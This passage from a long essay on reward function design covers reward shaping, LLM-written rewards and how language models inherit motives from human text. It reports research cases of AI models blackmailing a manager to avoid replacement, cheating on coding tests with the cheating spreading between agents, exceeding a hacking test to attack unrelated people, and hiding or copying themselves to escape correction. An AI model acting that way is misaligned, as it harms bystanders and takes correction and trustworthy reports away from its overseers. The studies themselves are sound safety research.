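Klassen's slides show this with a cyclist on a row of four positions, with the goal beyond the last one. A move in either direction along the row has a reward of −1, and the final move into the goal has a reward of 100. In one version, the designer adds 3 for every forward move. In another, the four positions have potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9, the goal also has 9, and $\gamma$ is 1, so the potentials add 3 for a forward move along the row and subtract 3 for a backward move.

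| Route | Original reward | 3 extra for each forward move | Bonus from potentials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight to the goal | 97 | 106 | 106 |
| One detour (a step back and forward again) | 95 | 107 | 104 |
| 100 detours | −103 | 206 | −94 |

With the simple bonus, every detour earns 1, so the cyclist gets the most reward by never arriving. With potentials, every route scores 9 more than before, so the straight one stays best. The agent gains a position's potential when it arrives there and loses it when it leaves, so the bonuses over a whole route add up to the last potential minus the first. If rewards are discounted and the task never ends, the bonuses add up to $-\Phi$ of the starting position, whatever the agent does.

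Ng, Harada and Russell also proved that any other kind of bonus, except one that rescales the whole reward function, can make the wrong behaviour best in some environment.

Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* later proved that a learner with these bonuses makes the same updates as one that gets no bonuses but starts with the potentials as its value estimates. This kind of shaping changes the agent's initial estimates of where reward lies without changing its goals. The ideal potential would be the true value of each situation, but a designer who already knew those values would have little need for a learner.

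Most successes in robot learning have used simpler, direct bonuses that lack this guarantee, according to *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* (2023). The theorem also doesn't help if the original reward was wrong, because it preserves the best policy for that reward. *Reward (Mis)design for autonomous driving* (2023) applied eight simple checks to published reward functions for self-driving cars and found flaws in nearly all of them.

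### Letting a language model write the code

Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Eureka*, cite a survey in which 92 percent of reinforcement learning researchers and practitioners said they designed rewards by trial and error, and 89 percent said the results were sub-optimal. They gave the job to GPT-4, at that time OpenAI's strongest language model. Eureka works in a loop:

1. GPT-4 receives a description of the task in words and the part of the simulator's code that lists what a reward could depend on, such as the position of a robot's fingertips.
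2. It writes 16 reward functions as Python programs.
3. The system trains a simulated robot with each program and scores the result with a fitness function that belongs to the task.
4. GPT-4 receives the best program, with a report of how each part of its reward changed during training, and writes 16 revisions.

Each run goes through the loop five times, and Ma and colleagues made five runs for every task.

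In one example, a robot hand has to turn an object to a given angle. GPT-4's first program added a reward for reaching that angle to one based on the distance between the fingertips and the object. Later versions changed the formulas and weights and added a penalty for spinning the object too fast. As printed, that penalty works backwards, because it is largest just above the speed limit of 0.5 and shrinks as the object spins faster, from about 0.6 at a speed of 0.6 to less than 0.01 at a speed of 1.5. A person checking the code might have rejected it, but the loop selects programs by their scores.

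Ma and colleagues tested Eureka on 29 tasks with 10 kinds of robot and compared it with the reward functions written by the tasks' designers. Eureka did at least as well on 24 of the tasks, or 83 percent, with an average improvement of 52 percent on a normalised score. The learner's settings had been tuned to suit the human reward functions, so the comparison probably did not favour Eureka. Most of Eureka's reward functions had little in common with the human ones, and a few tended to reward what the human ones penalised. Without the report on each part of the reward, the average score on the nine tasks from one benchmark fell by 28.6 percent. A simulated hand also learned to spin a pen by practising first on easier versions of the task.

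Later systems extended the search or changed how candidates are judged. In 2024, some of the same researchers released DrEureka, in which the language model also decides how to vary the simulator's physics so that the trained behaviour still works on a real robot. They used it to train a robot dog to walk on a yoga ball. In 2025, Pengyi Li and colleagues published R*, which recombines parts of different reward programs. The language model also writes several critics that vote on which of two stretches of behaviour is better, and R* uses the votes to adjust the numbers in the program. REvolve, published the same year by Rishi Hazra and colleagues, is designed for tasks such as driving, where good behaviour is hard to measure. People compare videos of the trained agents, and their preferences determine which reward programs are kept. *Habitats* (2026) also searches over rewards written in Python.

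In all these systems, people set the task and the standard of success. Eureka's fitness scores came with the tasks, and REvolve's came from people watching videos. GPT-4 had also learned from human text what a reward program looks like and how a hand holds an object. Eureka is good evidence that people don't have to write a reward function once they know what they want and can measure it, but nobody has a score for most of what people want from each other, such as kindness or honesty.

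### Three proposals for building in motives

In *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, LeCun (2022), then chief AI scientist at Meta, proposed a machine whose behaviour comes from built-in objectives. To plan, the machine uses a model of the world to predict the states a series of actions would lead to. A cost module scores each predicted state by how uncomfortable the machine would be in it, and the machine picks the series with the lowest total. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* explains that the cost module has two parts. The intrinsic cost is hard-wired, never changes, and measures immediate discomfort, such as damage to the machine. The critic learns to predict future values of the intrinsic cost.

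LeCun suggested several drives for the intrinsic cost. A robot could feel good when it stands up, so that it learns to walk, when its battery is full, or when it meets something new. It could also feel good when it perceives joy in people nearby, which would give it empathy. A robot can measure its battery and posture, but it needs a detector to measure joy, and a machine that plans for the lowest cost will look for whatever triggers the detector. If the detector responds to smiles, both kindness and flattering lies will trigger it.

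Byrnes made a similar objection in his 2023 essay *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*. A reader in the LessWrong discussion *Yann LeCun, A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* saw an advantage in keeping the machine's drives in one separate place where people could inspect them, but said that how to specify them was a big open question. Because the intrinsic cost is fixed, learning can neither corrupt it nor correct a mistake in it.

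Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for work on neural networks, made a simpler proposal in August 2025. He said companies should build something like a maternal instinct into machines that become more intelligent than people, so that the machines treat people as a mother treats her baby (Fortune, 2025). He thought people should not try to dominate such machines. He also said he did not know how to build this instinct technically.

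Natural selection has built parental care into mammals. In 2014, Catherine Dulac's laboratory at Harvard showed that certain neurons in the hypothalamus of mice control this behaviour. When the researchers activated them in males that would otherwise attack pups, the males groomed the pups instead. To give an artificial agent a similar motivation, a designer would need to write one rule for what counts as a baby and another for what is good for it. Animals use crude signs for the first, which is why chicks can imprint on humans. The second would be hard to write even with a perfect rule for recognising people, because a mother often overrules a toddler for his own good, and most adults would not want a machine to do that to them.

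LeCun replied that Hinton had proposed a simplified version of LeCun's own approach. According to The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton urges researchers to design AI with nurturing instincts*, LeCun wants machines that can act only to achieve the objectives people give them, within built-in guardrails. These include subservience to humans, empathy, and simple rules such as not running people over and not swinging an arm near people while holding a kitchen knife. Engineers could write a usable version of the knife rule today because cameras and software can detect people. Subservience is much harder to specify, since people give conflicting orders and sometimes give orders because the machine has misled them.

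In a 2025 essay, Silver and Sutton propose letting users guide the reward function. If a user asks for help getting fit, a neural network could turn the request into a reward based on the user's heart rate, sleep and steps. For someone learning Spanish, the reward might be based on exam results. Users would also report how satisfied they are, and the network would gradually adjust the reward to satisfy them better. Silver and Sutton think this could stop a machine from making too many paperclips, because people would show concern long before it had used up the Earth's resources. They add that there is no guarantee of perfect alignment.

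Suppose the fitness reward is half the day's steps divided by 10,000, plus half the hours of sleep divided by 8. A user who walks 8,000 steps and sleeps for seven hours gives the agent a reward of 0.84. In an example from *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (Byrnes, 2025), the agent attaches the step tracker to a paint shaker. If the tracker then counts 40,000 steps, the reward is 2.44. If the designer capped the count at 10,000 steps, the paint shaker would still raise the reward to 0.94. The agent could also get more reward by drugging the user to increase sleep, or by bribing whoever marks the Spanish exam.

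Byrnes argues that user feedback does not solve this, because the agent can get good feedback by pressuring or manipulating the user. He compares the range of possible rewards to a snake pit with a hundred dimensions. A clever way of choosing among rewards does not help if all of them lead to bad outcomes.

Silver and Sutton's process would probably work for the paint shaker, because the user would notice, complain, and get a better reward function. Byrnes accepts that this kind of correction works now and will keep working for some time. He expects it to fail once an agent can plan well enough to foresee it. Such an agent can hide what it is doing or copy itself elsewhere before its makers change its reward function. To rely on correction at that stage, designers would need a reward function that makes the agent accept being corrected, and nobody knows how to write one.

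### Why such an agent would not care about people

Byrnes argues more generally that an agent trained on an ordinary reward function will not care whether people live or die. He asks readers to imagine seeing a man called Ahmed in a queue and learning that he wants ice cream and that people who queue get some. This gives them a reason to join the queue only if they like ice cream themselves. Understanding what Ahmed thinks and feels doesn't make them care about him, since hunters also work out what their prey is thinking.

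Most people react differently because they also want to fit in, particularly with people they admire. Byrnes attributes this to innate social drives, which he thinks more than 95 percent of people have. An agent without them would learn a lot about people but treat them like any other part of its surroundings. It would cooperate whenever doing so served its goals. Its makers might see it cooperate in 95 percent of situations and expect the same in the remaining 5 percent, where betraying them would serve its goals better. Byrnes thinks people make this mistake because their own social drives make caring about others seem like the normal result of intelligence.

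The first part of the argument seems right, and the experiments with simpler agents are consistent with it. The agent that left a fence open for a pet gained only from the pet's unpredictability. But indifference alone does not make an agent dangerous, since a chess program is indifferent to people and harms nobody. The danger Byrnes describes also requires the agent to pursue long-term goals in the real world and be able to outplan its makers. A designer could limit the agent to goals for the next hour, and some DeepMind researchers have studied such a method. Byrnes considers it too restrictive because it gives up the long-range planning that Silver and Sutton want.

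An agent that plans judges its options by its learned value function, which can disagree with even a perfectly written reward function. For example, people often refuse to try a highly addictive drug because they don't want to become addicts, although the drug would strongly trigger their reward signal. Some alcoholics take disulfiram, which makes drinking unpleasant, and so change their own reward function to fit what they value. This is good for the alcoholic, but an engineer would worry about a machine that changed its own reward function. A commenter on Byrnes's *Reward Function Design* goes further and asks why a designer who could write a motivation perfectly in code would use a reward function at all, instead of putting the motivation directly into the part of the machine that plans.

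### A field that hardly exists

In *We need a field of Reward Function Design* (December 2025), Byrnes called for researchers to take up the problem. He estimated that a 300-page textbook on reinforcement learning spends a few paragraphs on what the reward function should be and the rest on how to maximise it. He says neuroscientists who work with AI also mostly study how the brain learns from reward and pay little attention to the steering subsystem, which supplies the reward.

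He uses lying to illustrate the problem. A designer might want to penalise an agent for lying but not for getting caught, because a penalty for getting caught would teach it to lie more carefully. An ordinary reward function cannot make this distinction, since it can only penalise lies that someone detects. To penalise lying itself, the reward would have to depend on what the agent is thinking as well as on what it does.

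Byrnes thinks human social drives work this way, so he has spent years trying to reverse-engineer them. To build his proposed circuit for compassion and admiration into a machine, engineers would have to find the machine's concepts of people and their feelings in its trained network and connect them to the reward. This is the same symbol grounding problem that arises for genes, except that engineers can inspect the trained network directly.

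He does not want to copy the human drives exactly. An agent with only compassion might try to maximise pleasure by putting everyone on a heroin drip, and one that wanted only admiration might brainwash people into adoring it. He has considered giving a machine both drives, at carefully chosen strengths, along with a strong dislike of being confused. He hopes it would then come to take pride in honesty, but he expects even this plan, his favourite, to fail. He still thinks a solution probably exists, because some people are both very capable and kind, so at least one kind of reward function can produce this combination.

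### Replies

Some replies to Byrnes's *We need a field of Reward Function Design* question how much the reward function matters. Byrnes had contrasted a person, who learns to drive in about a week with little instruction, with companies that have spent billions of dollars and many years on self-driving cars. Readers answered that a new driver has already spent years looking at the world and watching other people drive, and that engineers have spent a century adapting roads, signs and rules to human abilities. This is a good objection to using driving as evidence for the importance of reward functions, but it doesn't affect the argument about indifference, which concerns what an agent does with its abilities.

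Sutton has questioned the fear behind the argument, asking in a talk that Byrnes quotes whether the threat is a property of AI systems, which do not yet exist in the form people fear, or something people project onto them. Byrnes answers that Silver and Sutton predict what such systems will be able to do by reasoning about their algorithms, and that the systems' motives can be predicted the same way.

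Another reader suggested that companies will have to solve misspecification anyway, because an agent that cheats on its tasks is not very useful. Byrnes agreed that companies would fix ordinary cheating, but he expected the same fixes to fail on an agent that could plan around them.

A comment in *Reward Function Design* proposes making agents risk-averse with a reward function simple enough for people to verify. Suppose an agent starts with nothing and values $w$ dollars at $1 - e^{-w/100}$, which can never exceed 1. A guaranteed payment of 500 dollars is worth 0.993 to it. A rebellion with a 99 percent chance of unlimited wealth and a 1 percent chance of nothing is worth 0.99, so the agent takes the payment. Byrnes objects that such an offer matters only while people control what the agent can get. If the agent has already earned 1,000 dollars on its own, another 500 adds less than 0.00005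 to the value. The proposal might keep a confined agent cooperative, but it would not make the agent care about anyone.

In *Foom & Doom 2* (2025), Byrnes expects misspecification to become a serious problem again because reward functions are written in code and not in natural language. The reply most relevant to present systems came from a reader of his December essay, who pointed out that companies already train language models with rewards that begin as text. A company describes the behaviour it wants in a long document, and another language model, the judge, scores answers against it. The designers can then write "be honest" and rely on the judge to apply the words to cases they never thought of. This weakens Byrnes's claim, since a concept like honesty can enter a reward function without anyone defining it in code. It does not solve his problem with lying, because the judge can penalise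 only the lies it recognises. The judge also learned its concept of honesty from human writing.

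## What language models take over from human text

Language models have no genes or upbringing, but they have absorbed far more human writing than any child. Meta trained Llama 3, released in 2024, on about 15 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Reading that much would take a person about 3,000 lifetimes, at eight hours a day for 70 years each. If people acquire much of their motivation from other people, as the cultural view holds, today's models could already have acquired some of it from that text.

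### Culture first, reward afterwards

In pretraining, the model receives a passage up to some point and assigns a probability to every possible next token. The penalty is $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability it assigned to the token that actually came next. For the last word of "The widow folded the letter and began to cry," a model that gave "cry" a probability of 0.2 gets a penalty of 1.61, and one that gave it 0.5 gets 0.69. Training adjusts the model's billions of parameters to lower the penalty, and a model that can infer how the widow feels will get a lower penalty on many sentences like this one.

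The company then trains the model to write as one character, a helpful assistant, by rewarding answers that people or a judge model prefer. Companies now add a further stage, according to a review of 2025 by Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI (quoted in Willison, 2025). They use reinforcement learning on mathematics and code puzzles whose answers a program can check.

A language model learns from stories when nothing is at stake for it, and gets a reward function only afterwards. A child has innate drives from birth, so hunger, pain and other people's faces make what she hears matter to her long before she can follow a story. Those drives continue for life, whereas the model's reward signal normally stops when training does. Pretraining also differs from evolution because it corrects the model at every token, while evolution gets one result from each life.

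Karpathy thinks pretraining does for language models part of what evolution does for animals. His October 2025 essay *Animals vs Ghosts* gives the example of a newborn zebra, which runs within minutes of birth. It could not have learned to run that fast, so evolution must have set much of its brain in advance. An artificial agent that began reinforcement learning with random parameters would only twitch. Engineers aren't going to rerun evolution, but they can pretrain a model on documents from the internet, which Karpathy calls "our crappy evolution". This gets the parameters into a good enough state for reinforcement learning to start from. Later that month, he told Dwarkesh Patel that the result is a ghost and not an animal, because it comes from imitating people's data. He thought engineers could and should make these ghosts more like animals over time.

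Pretraining is more like evolution in providing abilities than in providing motivation. A zebra inherits both the ability to run and the urge to stay close to its mother, whereas pretraining, in Byrnes's terms, trains the learning subsystem but adds nothing to the steering subsystem.

### Whether a predictor has a goal

Karpathy was partly answering Richard Sutton, who had made a stronger objection in an interview with Patel in September 2025. Sutton holds that having a goal is the essence of intelligence, and he denied that predicting the next token counts as such a goal, because the prediction changes nothing in the world. He argued that a model that imitates people learns from their text what a person would say in a situation, but not whether it was the right thing to say. When Patel brought up Henrich's work on how people learn from their culture, Sutton replied that imitation is a small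 addition to the trial-and-error learning that children share with other animals.

In the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview* (2025), Patel argued that imitation is continuous with reinforcement learning, since each token can be treated as a one-step episode with a reward for predicting it well. He accepted that imitation teaches the model only what people are likely to write, but thought it obviously helps the model learn from real outcomes later.

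That is a good answer about learning, but it does not refute Sutton's point about goals. If the model has a goal in pretraining, it is accurate prediction, which is not one of the goals people write about. A model trained on *A Christmas Carol* gets as much credit for predicting Scrooge's meanness at the start as for predicting his generosity at the end.

Predicting a motivated character can still produce motivated behaviour. Suppose an engineer connects a pretrained model to an email account and prompts it with a letter from a debt collector who never gives up. The model predicts the collector's next letter, the system sends it, and the debtor has to deal with a persistent creditor. On this account, pretraining gives a model many characters with their own motives, and post-training makes one of them the default.

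Christina Lu and colleagues found some support for this in *The Assistant Axis* (January 2026). They recorded the internal activity of three open models playing 275 characters, including an editor, a jester and a ghost. The main dimension along which the characters differed was how closely they resembled the assistant. This dimension existed before post-training, when it was associated with helpful human types such as consultants and coaches. The assistant therefore seems to have started as a mixture of people that the models could already imitate. In long conversations about a user's emotional troubles or the model's own nature, the models tended to drift away from the assistant character.

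### Preferences that fit on one scale

If a model had taken over human motives, its choices should at least be consistent. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tested this on 23 models with 500 short descriptions of possible events, such as "You receive a pet parrot". The model saw two at a time and had to name the one it preferred. They asked each question in both orders, so a model that always answered "A" would come out as indifferent. They then gave each outcome $x$ an average utility $m_x$ and a variance $v_x$, chosen to fit the answers as well as possible under the rule

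$$\Pr(\text{the model picks } x \text{ over } y) = \Phi\left(\frac{m_x - m_y}{\sqrt{v_x + v_y}}\right)$$

Here $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the parrot has an average of 1, another gift has an average of 0, and both have a variance of 0.5, the model should choose the parrot 84 percent of the time.

Mazeika and colleagues fitted a utility scale to some of each model's choices. The larger the model, the better the scale predicted its other choices. Larger models also had fewer circular preferences, in which a model prefers $x$ to $y$, $y$ to $z$ and $z$ to $x$. Random choices would make a quarter of all triples circular, since two of the eight possible patterns are circular, but the largest models had circular preferences in less than 1 percent of triples. When asked open questions, such as which painting they would save from a burning museum, the largest models named the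 option with the highest utility more than 60 percent of the time.

Some of what language models take over from human text is ugly. Mazeika and colleagues fitted a curve $a\ln N + b$ to the utility a model assigns to saving $N$ lives in each country, then used the curves to work out exchange rates between countries. If two countries both have an $a$ of 1 but their values of $b$ differ by 2.3, one life in the favoured country is worth $e^{2.3}$, or about 10, in the other. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, traded roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. When asked outright, the same model may deny that it prefers one country's people to another's.

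When GPT-4o chose between 1,000 dollars now and a larger sum later, it discounted the later sum along a hyperbolic curve, as people do. A model doesn't age or have bills to pay, so it has no reason of its own to want money sooner and must have picked up the pattern from people. The preferences of larger models are also more alike, even when different companies built them, and Mazeika and colleagues suspect that overlapping pretraining data is the cause.

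Other researchers doubt that such preferences are stable. In 2024, Paul Röttger and colleagues gave models the statements of a popular political quiz. The models answered differently when they had to pick one of the quiz's options than when they could write freely, and small changes in wording also changed their answers. In 2025, Ariba Khan, Stephen Casper and Dylan Hadfield-Menell reported similar instability for questions about cultural values. They also re-examined the comparison of lives and found that the ranking of countries depended heavily on not letting the model call the lives equal.

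The low rate of circular choices is hard to explain as noise, so the larger models have something like an ordering of outcomes. The exchange rates are much less trustworthy because they depend on a forced answer and a fitted curve. Neither result shows that a model would make any effort to bring about what it ranks highest. A well-read historian could consistently rank the outcomes of the Thirty Years' War by how much a Swedish general would have liked them, without sharing the general's preferences.

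### Emotion concepts that change what a model does

To find out whether a system acts on a value or only knows about it, one needs to intervene on whatever represents the value inside the system and see whether behaviour changes. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) did this in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, using Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model made by their employer, Anthropic. For each of 171 emotion words, the model wrote 1,200 short stories about a character who felt that way. The researchers averaged the model's internal activity over the stories for one emotion and subtracted the average across all the emotions. The result was an "emotion vector", a direction in the activity that they could measure in other texts and strengthen or weaken.

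The vectors respond to meaning as well as to words. When a user reports taking a painkiller and asks for more, the vector for "terrified" activates more strongly if the dose is 8,000 milligrams than if it is 1,000, though the rest of the message is identical.

They also affect choices. The researchers had the model choose between 64 activities in all 4,032 ordered pairs, then converted the results into Elo ratings, the system used to rank chess players. "Be trusted with something important to someone" scored 2,465, formatting data into tables 1,374, and helping to defraud elderly people 583. Adding the "blissful" vector while the model processed the name of an activity raised that activity's rating by 212 points on average. On the usual Elo scale, this increase raises an even chance of being chosen to 77 percent. The "hostile" vector lowered the rating by 303 points, which reduces an even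 chance to 15 percent.

In another test, an early version of the model played an assistant at a fictional company. It learned that it would soon be replaced and that the manager responsible was having an affair. It blackmailed him in 22 percent of runs, in 72 percent when the researchers slightly strengthened the "desperate" vector, and in none when they strengthened "calm". On programming tasks that were impossible to pass without cheating, the cheating rate was about 5 percent when they strongly weakened the "desperate" vector and about 70 percent when they strongly strengthened it. In the example they describe, the model's written reasoning showed no sign of desperation.

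Something the model learned in order to predict frightened and desperate people now pushes its own behaviour the way fear and desperation push theirs, which goes beyond knowing about emotions. But Sofroniew and colleagues found no lasting activity that carries the assistant's mood through a conversation, which is an important difference from human emotion. The vectors follow whichever emotion matters for the next few words, whether it belongs to the assistant, the user or a character in a story. The model can recover how a character felt by looking back at earlier text, whereas an animal's hunger persists without a reminder. Stanford's Luo Lab, which studies the brain, thinks it debatable whether we can learn anything about emotion in biological brains from such findings.

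### Calling an act harmful and doing it anyway

A model, like a person, can do something it knows is wrong. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested the hacking skills of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 with internet access and without the usual safeguards. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs the model went beyond what the test allowed and affected real people or organisations. In the worst case, it tried to attack people who had nothing to do with the test.

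Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed that case in a simulation for the institute. They stopped the model just before the harmful step and added to its notes up to 16 pieces of evidence that the target was a real and unconnected person. Then they either let it carry on or asked it about the target. With about four pieces of evidence, it answered more often than not that an attack would be harmful and outside its task. With all 16, it still attacked in every run. When the notes also contained an explicit instruction not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

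Six of the seven models that Järviniemi and colleagues compared often attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that an attack would harm real people. The seventh, Claude Opus 5.5, did not attack, but its reasoning suggested that it sometimes suspected its conduct was being tested. The size of the gap between what the models said and what they did depends partly on the question asked. When the researchers asked only whether the target was real, they found clear evidence of a gap in just three models.

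The result fits Byrnes's argument that an agent can understand people without caring about them, but the models may instead have cared somewhat about their victims and cared more about finishing the task. The models that attacked often gave bad reasons for thinking that their victims were simulated. Järviniemi and colleagues, who call this motivated reasoning, listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid reason, all of which favoured that conclusion. An agent wholly indifferent to harm would hardly need such excuses. But the models considered real harm in only 11 to 57 percent of the runs in which they attacked, depending on the model, so this explanation doesn't apply to the other runs.

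Järviniemi and colleagues suggest, but have not tested, that the training meant to make models behave well carries over better to answering questions than to long, difficult tasks. If so, the models' concern for others is real but limited to one kind of situation. People's concern also varies with the situation, but a frown or a cry can usually bring it back, whereas 16 pieces of evidence did not bring back the models' concern.

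### What later training does to inherited motives

Sofroniew and colleagues compared Claude Sonnet 4.5 before and after post-training and found that what pretraining left behind mostly survived, though reinforcement learning could in principle have erased it. The two versions had very similar preferences among the 64 activities, except that the post-trained model liked harmful ones less. Post-training also strengthened the vectors for moods such as "brooding", "reflective" and "gloomy", and weakened those for "playful", "enthusiastic" and "spiteful". These changes were about equal for neutral and distressing questions, so post-training seems to have changed the character's general temperament.

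Even the version without post-training described itself as an AI assistant made by Anthropic when the researchers asked how it felt about being retired. Human writing now includes a lot about AI, and models presumably learn part of their role from it.

Later training can also bring out motives that nobody wanted. In November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that a model that learned to cheat on real coding exercises from the company's training also began to reason about malicious aims and sabotage work, though nobody had rewarded it for either. Safety training with chat-style questions made it behave well in chats, but it still misbehaved when working as an agent. When the instructions during training described the cheating as acceptable, the model still learned to cheat but did not develop the other misconduct.

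A likely explanation is that in human writing, people who cheat often also lie and sabotage. Rewarding the cheating therefore strengthened a whole type of person that the model had already learned from that writing. Permission to cheat broke the link, because someone who does what the instructions allow isn't that type of person. The same reward function can therefore have quite different effects on a model trained on human text than on a learner that starts with random settings, such as the pebble collector, which has no such type to strengthen.

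### Habits that pass between agents

Human culture is largely made up of habits that people pick up from one another, and language models increasingly work in groups. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents to test whether cheating spreads among them. Each agent got a programming problem in which one test was wrong, so correct code always failed that test. The instructions forbade writing code to suit the tests and told agents who couldn't finish honestly to stop and explain why. In most experiments, the agents could open a record of their teammates' code, which an automatic check had labelled accepted or rejected.

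| Situation | Agents that cheated |
|---|---|
| Working alone | 7% |
| Only honest work in the team's record | 4% |
| A teammate's accepted cheat in the record | 94% |
| New problem in the same conversation, after seeing an accepted cheat | 70% |
| New problem in the same conversation, after an empty record | 32% |
| New problem for a fresh agent, with notes from one that saw an accepted cheat | 39% |
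| New problem for a fresh agent, with notes from one that saw an empty record | 32% |

Rejecting cheats did not reliably stop other agents from cheating. When an AI reviewer checked the code, it rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them cheated too. Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents and planted one agent that persistently cheated in each. Agents could see the work of six neighbours, with no label marking any code as accepted. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44 percent cheated, compared with 2 percent of the others. Warnings from honest agents held the overall cheating rate to 12 percent after three rounds, compared with 30 percent when those agents stayed silent.

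Most of these experiments used a single OpenAI model, and models differ. Claude Opus 5.5 saw an accepted cheat 84 times and reported the faulty test every time. Vaid notes another 2026 study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats much more often than an OpenAI model, so which model copies more may depend on the setting.

Vaid offers two explanations. The label may work as permission, since telling lone agents that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests led 30 of 68 to cheat. The record may also show agents a method that works. Both explanations treat cheating as a means of passing, and the results fit that. Agents with an empty record never cheated, but those who saw six honest teammates fail cheated 14 percent of the time, although they had seen no cheating to copy. They wanted to pass, and honest work evidently would not let them.

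A habit of this kind would become a new end only if cheating attracted agents even when it led to nothing else they wanted, as the light still attracted the rats after the sugar had become sickening. One of Vaid's experiments looks similar. The record showed that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheat, and 68 percent still copied it, down from 96 percent. But the cheat was still useful, because it remained the only way to pass the faulty test. A better experiment would test whether agents who had learned to cheat still did so on a problem whose tests were all sound.

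The cheating also stopped when the networks moved on to a second problem, where all 3,055 agents followed the rule. The agents' parameters stayed fixed throughout, so anything they picked up depended on the text in their context and was lost when that text was gone. A fresh agent given only its predecessor's notes cheated little more than usual. In Rigoli's terms, these agents copied a method without taking over a goal.

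Training can make such transfers permanent. In 2025, Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues gave a model a preference for owls and had it write lists of numbers that never mentioned animals. A copy of the original model named the owl as its favourite animal 12 percent of the time before training on those numbers and about 60 percent of the time afterwards. The effect appeared only when both models had the same starting point. Companies often train new models on the output of old ones, so a habit that spread through a group of agents might pass to the new models this way. Vaid considers it an open problem whether an accepted cheat in a training set would do lasting damage.

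### Needs that text can only describe

A pretrained model can explain why people fast in Lent, how hungry they get and what they hope to gain by it, although it doesn't eat. Sofroniew and colleagues expect that models have internal concepts of hunger, tiredness and pain, just as they have concepts of emotions. But when a model writes as the assistant, it rarely claims such states outside role play, though an earlier Claude model did say it was wearing a blue blazer and a red tie.

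Language models seem to pick up fear of death from text more easily than hunger. In one of the blackmail tests, with the "calm" vector weakened, the model wrote that it had to choose between blackmail and death. It had no body to protect, but being switched off is similar enough to dying for stories about death to apply. Food has no counterpart that close, and the nearest may be the limit on how many tokens a model can use for a task. During one long programming session, the "desperate" vector rose as the model noticed that it had used about 501,000 tokens with work still to do. Hunger tracks a shortage of energy that can weaken and kill an animal, whereas the model was responding to a number in its text, and running out of tokens would only have ended the session.

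Karpathy made a similar distinction in November 2025. He traced animals' strongest drives, such as self-preservation, status and reproduction, to natural selection in a dangerous world. Language models, he thought, get their character mostly from imitating text, and reinforcement learning adds an urge to collect rewards on tasks. Because companies also select models by how many people like and use them, he expected the models to crave the average user's approval. Hayek thought the wish for approval might be the only innate part of learning to follow rules. If Karpathy is right, language models have a counterpart to that wish. It comes from a reward function that companies wrote, and the models learn from text most of what they do to win approval.

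## Whether one mind could rebuild a motivational system in a short time

Language models pick up human motives from text that took many generations to write. An agent without such text, or one whose makers wanted something better than human motives, would have to work out its motives for itself, perhaps in a few months. The main reason for doubting that it could is older than computers. In 1790 the politician Edmund Burke wrote, against the French revolutionaries, that each man's "private stock of reason" is small, and that people do better to draw on what nations have accumulated over the ages. Hayek's account of tradition as a source of values belongs to the same line of thought. Applied to motivation, the argument goes like this:

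1. Evolution and culture tested human drives and values on a vast number of lives.
2. These tests adjusted the drives and values to many facts about the world that nobody ever wrote down.
3. One mind working for a short time can't run that many tests, and it can't look up knowledge that nobody wrote down.
4. So one mind can't build an equally good motivational system in a short time.

*How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2012) cites a very rough estimate by the computer scientist Eric Baum that between 10³⁰ and 10⁴⁰ creatures have lived on Earth.

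Pain is an example of the unwritten knowledge. *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning* describes the Marsili family, who have a mutation that makes them feel pain only briefly. They break bones and collect scars, though they avoid the worst injuries of people who feel no pain at all. Pain therefore has to last long enough to protect people, and it is hard to see how anyone could have worked out the right duration from first principles. The essay also points out that people can starve themselves to death but can't kill themselves by refusing to breathe. Someone designing drives for food and air would have to decide which the agent could overrule, and natural selection has already settled many questions of this kind.

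### What it would cost to run evolution again

A computer could in principle supply the missing tests by repeating evolution. Shulman and Bostrom estimated the computing power this would take by counting neurons. The world has about 10¹⁹ insects, and if each had as many neurons as a fruit fly, 10⁵, that would make 10²⁴. They multiplied by ten to cover all other animals, which gives 10²⁵. Simulating one neuron takes about 1,000 arithmetic operations a second with a very simple model. A model that treats many neurons as a unit might need only one operation a second for each, and a detailed model about 10¹⁰. To fit a billion years of evolution into one year, the computer also has to run a billion times faster than life. The lowest and highest requirements are therefore

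$$10^{25} \times 10^{9} \times 1 = 10^{34} \qquad \text{and} \qquad 10^{25} \times 10^{9} \times 10^{10} = 10^{44}$$

operations a second, kept up for a year. (Shulman and Bostrom give the lower limit as 10³¹, but their own figures for neurons lead to 10³⁴.)

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, made a similar estimate for a report on when transformative AI might arrive. She multiplied about 10¹⁶ seconds of animal evolution by about 10²⁵ operations a second for all the nervous systems alive at one time, and got 10⁴¹ operations. This is close to Shulman and Bostrom's lowest requirement of 3 × 10⁴¹ over the year.

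The research institute Epoch AI measures the world's AI chips in units of the H100, a widely used Nvidia chip that can do about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations a second on 8-bit numbers. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that companies had sold the equivalent of about 20 million H100s by the end of 2025. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, total capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year. If it kept growing at that rate through 2026, the stock at the end of the year would be about 52 million. All of those chips, running for a year of 3.15 × 10⁷ seconds, could do

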